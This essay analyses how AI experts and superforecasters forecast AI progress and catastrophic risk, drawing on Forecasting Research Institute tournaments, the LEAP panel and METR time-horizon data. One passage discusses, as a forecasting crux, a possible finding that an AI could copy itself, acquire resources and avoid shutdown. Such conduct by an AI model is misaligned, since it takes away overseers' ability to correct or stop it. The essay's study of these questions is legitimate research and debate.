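People who work on AI know things that generalists don't, such as which methods are working and what their colleagues plan to try next. If that knowledge helps with forecasting, they should predict AI progress better than superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy but usually no special training in the subject. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters made forecasts on the same questions, some of which now have answers.

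### The tournament and its first answers

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for a forecasting tournament on AI and other subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated and forecast again. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

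By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three of them were about how well AI would do on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. Another was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

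| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Neither group expected the four outcomes, but the experts gave each one a higher probability than the superforecasters did. The outcomes weren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. If we treat them as a single event, it was about 2 to 4 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Someone who started with even odds on which group had the better picture of AI should then move to 70% or 80% in favour of the experts. Multiplying the four ratios as if the outcomes were independent would give a ratio of 65 and a probability of 98%.

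### Knowledge of AI, or a habit of expecting change?

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

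A general lean towards expecting change would produce both results. Suppose superforecasters give each of ten new technologies a 10% chance of a breakthrough and experts give each of them 25%. Neither group can tell which ones will succeed. The experts get the better average Brier score if two or more succeed, and the superforecasters do otherwise. A researcher who looked only at the successes would think the experts had foreseen them. In the BIN model, these experts have a higher μ (bias towards "yes") but no more γ (information).

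Informed experts would give higher probabilities than superforecasters to technologies that succeed and lower probabilities to those that stall. The tournament's experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both cases.

But the AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so the AI experts may have known something useful about AI while the climate experts were too hopeful about climate technology. Alternatively, people may choose to work in fields they expect to advance, which would make specialists everywhere too optimistic about their own subject, and AI may happen to be the field where that optimism made forecasts more accurate.

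A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing how the AI experts and climate experts forecast each other's subjects. If experts in general lean towards change, the AI experts should have been too hopeful about hydrogen as well. If specialists are too hopeful only about their own field, the AI experts should have been less hopeful about hydrogen than the climate experts were. Neither comparison would show whether the AI experts had real information about AI. To test that, the researcher would need to check whether the AI experts expected less progress than the superforecasters did on AI questions where progress was disappointing.

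Expertise seems to help in forecasting some subjects but not others. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of geopolitical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the subjects where expertise gave no advantage. So AI experts could have an advantage on AI that disappears when their scores are averaged with those of experts on other subjects.

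### Accuracy over all the resolved questions

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate across all the questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

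Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, though, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Forecasters who expect change score worse on such questions, so the experts could easily have an average overall score despite their better forecasts on AI.

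Taking the median forecast of all participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. In 2022, combining everyone's forecasts would therefore have helped much more than working out whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. The median was still no more accurate than trend extrapolation.

### What this does to arguments from track records

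Both camps on AI risk appeal to track records. Sceptics note that superforecasters think extinction from AI is much less likely than AI experts do. People concerned about the risk reply that the superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress.

The tournament gives little support to either argument. For each long-term risk the institute checked, the correlation between participants' short-term accuracy, measured up to 2025, and their estimates of the risk was close to zero and not statistically significant.

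Skill and risk estimates could still be related, because a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). With 169 people, that would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The scores also combine all question topics, and there were too few AI questions to give each person a reliable AI score.

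Skill at forecasting AI capabilities might not carry over to forecasting AI risk. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed scenario that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions held up, including the arrival of chatbots and then of AI agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on how governments and companies behave as well as on what the systems can do, so the people who are best at extending capability trends may have no advantage on much of the question.

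### A panel with many more questions about AI

The institute has since started a larger comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a survey that has collected forecasts about AI roughly every month since June 2025. The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. For questions about quantities, each person gives low, middle and high estimates, so researchers can see how unsure people are as well as what they expect.

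Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in the first three rounds. On questions where one direction clearly means more AI progress, their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time. Superforecasters expected less progress 26% of the time and more progress 4% of the time. One of the bigger gaps was over driverless cars. The median expert thought they would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. Superforecasters expected more progress in medicine, forecasting that AI-discovered drugs would earn 45% of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

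The differences between individual experts were far larger. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of that drug revenue, and another quarter expected them to bring in less than 10% of it. Across all questions of this kind, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. It is therefore hard to predict a forecaster's answer just from knowing that she is an expert.

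A person's branch of expertise is even less informative. When the institute compared the kinds of expert, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. If technical knowledge of AI pushed forecasts in a consistent direction, computer scientists should have differed from economists. Perhaps the useful knowledge had already spread to the economists, or computer scientists have plenty of it but draw conflicting conclusions from it.

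### A percentage that wasn't a probability

One of the panel's best-known results was based on a misreading of the survey question. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario, and contrasted this with AI company leaders' predictions of much faster progress.

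The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability of winning. Someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" should answer 23%. Someone who thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will, also answers 23% if she reports the average share she expects. But the first person sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance.

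The institute corrected the wording in November 2025, and the 23% now refers to the share of panelists. This weakens the contrast with company leaders, because readers can't infer the experts' probabilities from the shares they predicted.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a related complaint about a later round, which asked when AI would outperform superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment objects to calling the superforecasters' answers "bullish" and argues that the institute's blog post left out nuance that was in its full report. The company has a commercial interest in how people see superforecasters, but a summary had misled readers of the scenario result in much the same way.

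### The Millennium Prize forecast

Some of the panel's forecasts are already out of date. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert estimated 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

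According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

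One event can't refute a 10% forecast, but the panel's figures look low because they imply that AI would solve these problems about as fast as unaided mathematicians had, at least until 2030. Mathematicians had solved one in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution was about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly what the median expert said.

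Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers, so the proofs can't show which group knew more, though they do favour some individuals over others. A quarter of the experts had put the probability by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less, so the high forecasters gave the outcome at least five times the probability that the low forecasters did. Many of the high forecasters had relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Low forecasters ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. They also argued that solving olympiad problems, which pupils can do in an afternoon with known techniques, is little evidence of an ability to solve problems that need new concepts.

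Some forecasters gave low probabilities for a different reason, which the proofs don't affect. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so these forecasters thought the early dates were almost impossible to meet whatever AI achieved. A forecaster who thought the question would be settled by the award could have said 1% for 2027 because of the rules, even if she expected AI to produce a proof any day.

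### The forecasts for coding

The panel's experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hardest problems on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three.

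A better measure is the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calculates from more than a hundred software tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to show how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the human completion time at which the AI's chance of success on the curve is 80%, so it measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI works.

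The panel forecast this figure between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

This time the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, the reverse of 2022. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was also slightly earlier, 2047 against the experts' 2050. If the experts' advantage on the 2022 benchmarks had come from lasting private information about the pace of AI, they should have kept that advantage on software tasks, which many of them know well.

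The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth the panel expected by the end of the year had therefore happened before the survey ended.

Both groups' median forecasts were slower than the recent trend implied. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the pace before METR's latest update at one doubling roughly every four months. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, that pace gives about 6.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours around February 2027. METR's original paper, from March 2025, estimated a doubling time of about seven months. That slower pace gives about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the same as the median expert's forecast, so the panel may have been extending the older trend.

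METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Faisal, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

If models succeed half the time at tasks that take a week (40 hours), the panel's forecast of about 3.5 hours at 80% success could be right only if the 80% horizon were less than a tenth of the 50% horizon. If models succeed at week-long tasks 80% of the time, both groups' forecasts were too low by a factor of more than ten. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have risen from about 3 hours in May to more than 10 by late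 November. In that case, AI has probably passed the eight-hour mark that superforecasters expected in 2028 and experts in 2030, so the superforecasters were closer, though both groups were far off.

Estimates of AI time horizons depend partly on the statistical method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to distrust trends fitted to the early years, but it matters less for the panel's forecasts because difficulty rises steadily with task length beyond 30 minutes.

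### Why early answers make forecasters look slow

The forecasts that missed on AI capabilities tended to predict too little progress. The four misses from 2022 may all stem from one mistake about how fast language models would improve. The panel's misses are harder to excuse this way, because its members forecast after three more years of rapid progress, and the tournament's results were public before the coding and time-horizon surveys began.

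But forecasts that are too slow can be identified sooner than those that are too fast. A forecast that AI will reach a milestone in 2030 can be shown to be too slow if AI reaches it in 2026, but it can't be shown to be too fast until 2030 has passed. The institute also has more reason to write about a forecast that has already proved too slow than about one that could still be right. Most of the panel's forecasts for driverless cars, electricity use and drug sales won't be settled for years, and some may turn out too high, as the climate forecasts did. For now, the record is good evidence that both groups underestimated AI's performance on tests of mathematics and coding, but much weaker evidence that they underestimate its effects on the world.

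The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (0.99 divided by 0.91), and it will be almost as hard as it is now to tell which group forecast better.

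## Why did debate not close the gap on catastrophic risk?

The median forecasts of experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of two to four on AI test scores, but by much more on the probability that AI will kill large numbers of people. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 surviving. The researcher Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters.

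| AI causes | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The ratio shrinks as the deadline gets later, which suggests that the groups disagree partly about when AI will become dangerous. But the ratio of 200 deserves little weight, because people's answers are erratic when probabilities are tiny.

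### Paying people to persuade each other

Participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash prizes. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, describes the payments in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants earned nothing for their own estimates for 2100, because the organisers could not pay them for accuracy that far ahead. Instead, the organisers asked them to predict what other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded the closest predictions.

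Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, they were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Both groups lowered their estimates, so the superforecasters didn't move toward the experts.

If the superforecasters had thought the experts' 6% reflected private information, they should have raised their own figure. They lowered it, which suggests they had already allowed for the experts' worry or didn't think much evidence supported it.

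The experts' larger move may not have been due to persuasion. Karger says it could also reflect news at the time that more people were paying attention to AI safety. Dropout is another possibility. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left, the median would fall even if nobody changed their mind. Karger's impression is that those who left wouldn't have moved much anyway.

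The quality of the debate varied. In one exchange, an expert based his forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. One participant later recalled that feedback usually took more than a week and that most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames.

In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. Strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The difference between their long-run and short-run forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because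 someone who expects the danger to come late would make the same forecasts. Overestimating others' worry is a clear mistake, but a person can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI.

The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of experts on this measure, the median forecast for extinction was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting each other, perhaps since they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts. And people who assume that others share their view will score well if that view is common.

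### Eight weeks on one question

The tournament covered so many subjects that participants may not have had time to examine any of them thoroughly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up on AI risk alone, with 11 concerned and 11 sceptical participants. The estimates of 25% and 0.1% come from this study. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

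Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, all with very low estimates in the tournament. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI takes control but billions of people survive would not count.

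The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

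Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap remained. The sceptics had already heard many of the arguments during the tournament and kept their very low estimates, so people who find such arguments persuasive were unlikely to be among them. The study therefore can't show how a more typical doubter would respond.

### How the institute scored cruxes

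A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. The participants examined about 40 cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely the event in question was, and how likely existential catastrophe would be if that event happened and if it didn't.

One score, the value of information, measures how far a person expects the answer to a crux to move her estimate. It has to count moves in both directions, because a rational person's possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to her current one. In an example from the institute, a concerned person starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). Learning whether the event happens would remove about 5% of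 her uncertainty on average, as measured by entropy. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. For at least half the people in each group, the best crux was at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle.

The institute also scored how far each answer should narrow the gap between two people's estimates. They can expect the gap to narrow on average only if they disagree about how likely the event is. If they agree, each person's average posterior is the estimate she already has.

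The best crux by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, thinks the finding is 40% likely, and would move to 34% if it happened and 19% if it didn't. If the sceptics are right about the odds of the finding, she will almost certainly move to 19%, narrowing the gap by about 6 percentage points. If she is right about the odds, the sceptics' estimate will rise by less than half a percentage point on average.

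The effect in the study was smaller than in this example. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Even a dozen unrelated cruxes this good would leave about half the gap. But the participants considered only one crux at a time, so several surprises in the same direction might move them further than estimated here. They may also have been wrong about how they would react, and there is little research on whether people can predict their own changes of mind.

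Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were both weak cruxes, so it is less surprising that the two camps can watch AI exceed forecasts in mathematics and coding without their views on extinction risk moving much closer.

The crux that would move the concerned group most was whether alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would change their minds about the risk by 2030. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI to at least 5%. Neither was a top crux for the other side. The institute thinks the most likely explanation for these choices is that people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. If so, each group treats its own side's estimates as informative and gives much less weight to the other side's.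 Agreement theorems don't apply to people who distrust each other in this way.

### What the two groups still disagreed about

Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that it would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by then. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

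The sceptics and the concerned group also disagreed about whether AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The sceptics had more faith in society's response. They gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions or prohibitive costs, while the concerned group gave 4%.

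Some of these disagreements came from a difference over what counts as good evidence. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics generally didn't. If an argument has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, there is only a 33% chance that every step holds. But its conclusion could still be true for some other reason, so the argument's weakness doesn't by itself justify an estimate of 0.1%. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, which is why the METR question mattered to them. More debate of the same kind was therefore unlikely to persuade them.

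The groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included AI misalignment halving the human population, and AI lowering average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the sceptics gave 30%. If the sceptics' risk were the same every year, the chance of one happening before 2100 would be nearly 3%, more than 20 times their estimate for existential catastrophe. So they must expect most of the danger either to come later or to stop short of extinction. Because the question changed both the period and the outcomes, the answers can't show which matters more.

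Some of the sceptics considered themselves concerned about AI risk. One wrote that a 1% risk was high, and another that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. In the larger tournament, the organisers asked experts and superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share.

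### Does learning the arguments make people worry?

In Field's survey, the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were also the least worried. This seems to support an explanation based on private information, in this case published arguments that some experts haven't read. If so, reading those arguments would make the sceptics more worried.

The sample makes this hard to judge. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, plus about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Of the 111 who responded, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. When respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57,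 academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

People who apply for a safety fellowship are usually worried about AI already, and they learn the vocabulary there. This self-selection can produce the whole correlation between knowing the concepts and being worried, even if learning them changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers are worried, and that half of those 20 go on to study safety, compared with 5% of the others. If nobody changes their mind, 10 of the 14 who study safety are worried (71%), compared with 10 of the 86 who don't (12%).

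Other results from the survey suggest that people can worry without knowing the theory. Although 63% of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 40% agreed without knowing what the term means. Conversely, the sceptics in the 22-person study learned the arguments thoroughly and still put the risk at 0.12%.

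Neither result rules out private information as the explanation. People can agree that researchers should be concerned and still put the risk far below 20%, and the sceptics were in the smaller study because they had been hard to persuade. To separate learning from self-selection, researchers would have to teach safety concepts to a random half of a group of AI experts and compare the two halves' estimates some months later.

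Self-selection also affects the tournament's estimates. The experts volunteered, so they were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists tend to take AI risk seriously. But selection could also have lowered the experts' estimates, because the most worried may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

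### People who worry about AI worry about other risks too

In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates of the risks from biological threats and nuclear weapons. Special knowledge of AI wouldn't explain why they were also more worried about disasters that have nothing to do with AI.

The gap between experts and superforecasters also appeared in forecasts about nuclear war. A commenter on the institute's announcement notes that the nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI was 7.9. Private information could explain both gaps only if AI experts and nuclear experts each had secret or specialised evidence that raised their estimates by almost the same factor. A simpler explanation is that experts in both fields generally tend to expect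 disaster, or that recruitment attracted worried people in both.

The tournament's pandemic forecasts allow a closer comparison. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) uses them to ask whether faster scientific progress would be worth the danger of engineered viruses. The median expert gave an 8% chance that, before 2050, such a virus would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, while the median superforecaster gave 1.5%. For a non-engineered pathogen, the medians were 5% and 1.69%.

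The experts' risk estimates were about five times as high as the superforecasters' for engineered pathogens, but also three times as high for other pathogens. Knowledge of genetic engineering can't explain that threefold difference. If the experts' general outlook tripled both estimates, their knowledge of genetic engineering accounts for a further factor of only 1.8, which falls to 1.1 in the forecasts for 2100. This calculation could understate the effect of the experts' knowledge, since people who study pandemics may also know more than superforecasters about natural ones. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates.

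Karger doesn't think the correlation between forecasts of different risks is a flaw. One reason is that the risks are connected. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly might reasonably expect it to help people make biological weapons or to make nuclear war more likely. The other is that people may disagree about how fragile society is, which would affect their estimates for every kind of disaster.

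Suppose two people agree that AI has a 10% chance of causing a major disaster this century and nuclear war a 20% chance. One thinks that one in ten major disasters would end in extinction, and the other thinks one in a hundred would. The first person therefore estimates the risk of extinction at 1% from AI and 2% from nuclear war, and the second at 0.1% and 0.2%. Their estimates differ tenfold for both risks, although they agree on how likely AI is to cause a major disaster and neither is biased.

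Karger says the tournament can't distinguish a belief that society is fragile from general pessimism. A researcher could try to separate them using a risk whose frequency scientists know fairly well, such as large volcanic eruptions, by asking people how often it happens and, separately, how badly society would cope. Someone who thinks society is fragile should get the frequency about right but expect a worse aftermath, while a pessimist should also overestimate the frequency.

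The worried experts may be right about how fragile society is, but that view doesn't come from their knowledge of AI. An engineer who trains AI models has no special insight into how countries recover from famines or wars. Someone who trusts her judgement about AI has good reason to move towards her view of what the technology will do, but not towards her view of how well people would cope.

### Disagreement about progress or about its consequences?

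Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated disagreement about the speed of AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects, which most surveys mix together. They asked economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents first gave overall forecasts, then gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and forecast the economy again under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

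A person's overall forecast should equal the average of her forecasts for different scenarios, weighted by how likely she thinks each scenario is. Two people can therefore disagree because they give the scenarios different probabilities or because they expect different things to happen in the same scenario. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 4% a year with rapid AI progress and 2% without it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3%. Now suppose two other economists both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects rapid progress to bring growth of 3% and the other expects 7%. Their overall forecasts are 2.3% and 3.5%. Better evidence about the pace of AI would bring the first pair together but not the second.

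Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which measures how much of the spread in a set of forecasts comes from each source. They found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, not about how soon such AI would arrive. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario covered a much wider range. Differences between the groups were small compared with differences within them, so AI company employees didn't hold their views because of shared knowledge that economists lacked.

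Most of these experts expected substantial AI progress but only modest economic change. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet the median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected only 3.5% growth, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62% to 55% by 2050.

The result is about growth and jobs, and disagreement about extinction could have different causes. But a survey of participants after the tournament found something similar. Participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform society as much) arrives by 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Without that assumption, the same people's median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI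 had been 0.225% and 2%. The experts' median was therefore six times the superforecasters' with the assumption, compared with about nine times without it. For extinction by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070, the medians were 3% among superforecasters and 7% among experts.

An employee who has seen an unreleased model may know better than outsiders how soon very capable AI will arrive. These results suggest that sharing what she knows would settle only a small part of the disagreement about extinction, because people who assume the same arrival date still disagree about what happens next.

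## What do people inside AI companies know before others do?

Employees of AI companies learn some things before outsiders do, and how far ahead they are limits how much of a disagreement private information can explain. In *How useful is the information you get* (Buck and Anders, 2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tries to estimate that lead. He compares a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, including all the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball that shows him what he will know in the future without the job. He asks how many months ahead the crystal ball would have to show to be as useful as the job to someone trying to make AI go well. In May 2026, his median guess was 2.5 months.

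A lead of 2.5 months is small compared with most disagreements about AI. If the length of the tasks that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as it has recently, a person 2.5 months ahead sees AI that can handle tasks about 1.6 times as long. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study gave dates about 400 years apart for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. An outsider whose own estimate of the risk rarely moves by more than a percentage point or two in 2.5 months should usually expect inside information to move it by about that much.

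The figure is Shlegeris's informed guess. He says he isn't very sure of it and would like someone to do a proper survey, though it is close to the median answer from the company staff he has asked. He is also unusually well connected for an outsider. He talks to company researchers all the time and hears a lot of rumours, so someone who relies on newspapers is further behind than he is. Employees don't know everything either, because they have to wait for news of competitors like anyone else and companies keep some projects secret from their own staff.

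### Three kinds of inside knowledge

Shlegeris thinks the most important inside knowledge is about safety practice. Employees know more than outsiders about what goes wrong when their company trains a model to behave as intended, and how the company fixes those problems and prevents misuse. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. A commenter on the post replies that companies already publish a fair amount about it. Employees can also see how their managers react to evidence that a model is misaligned.

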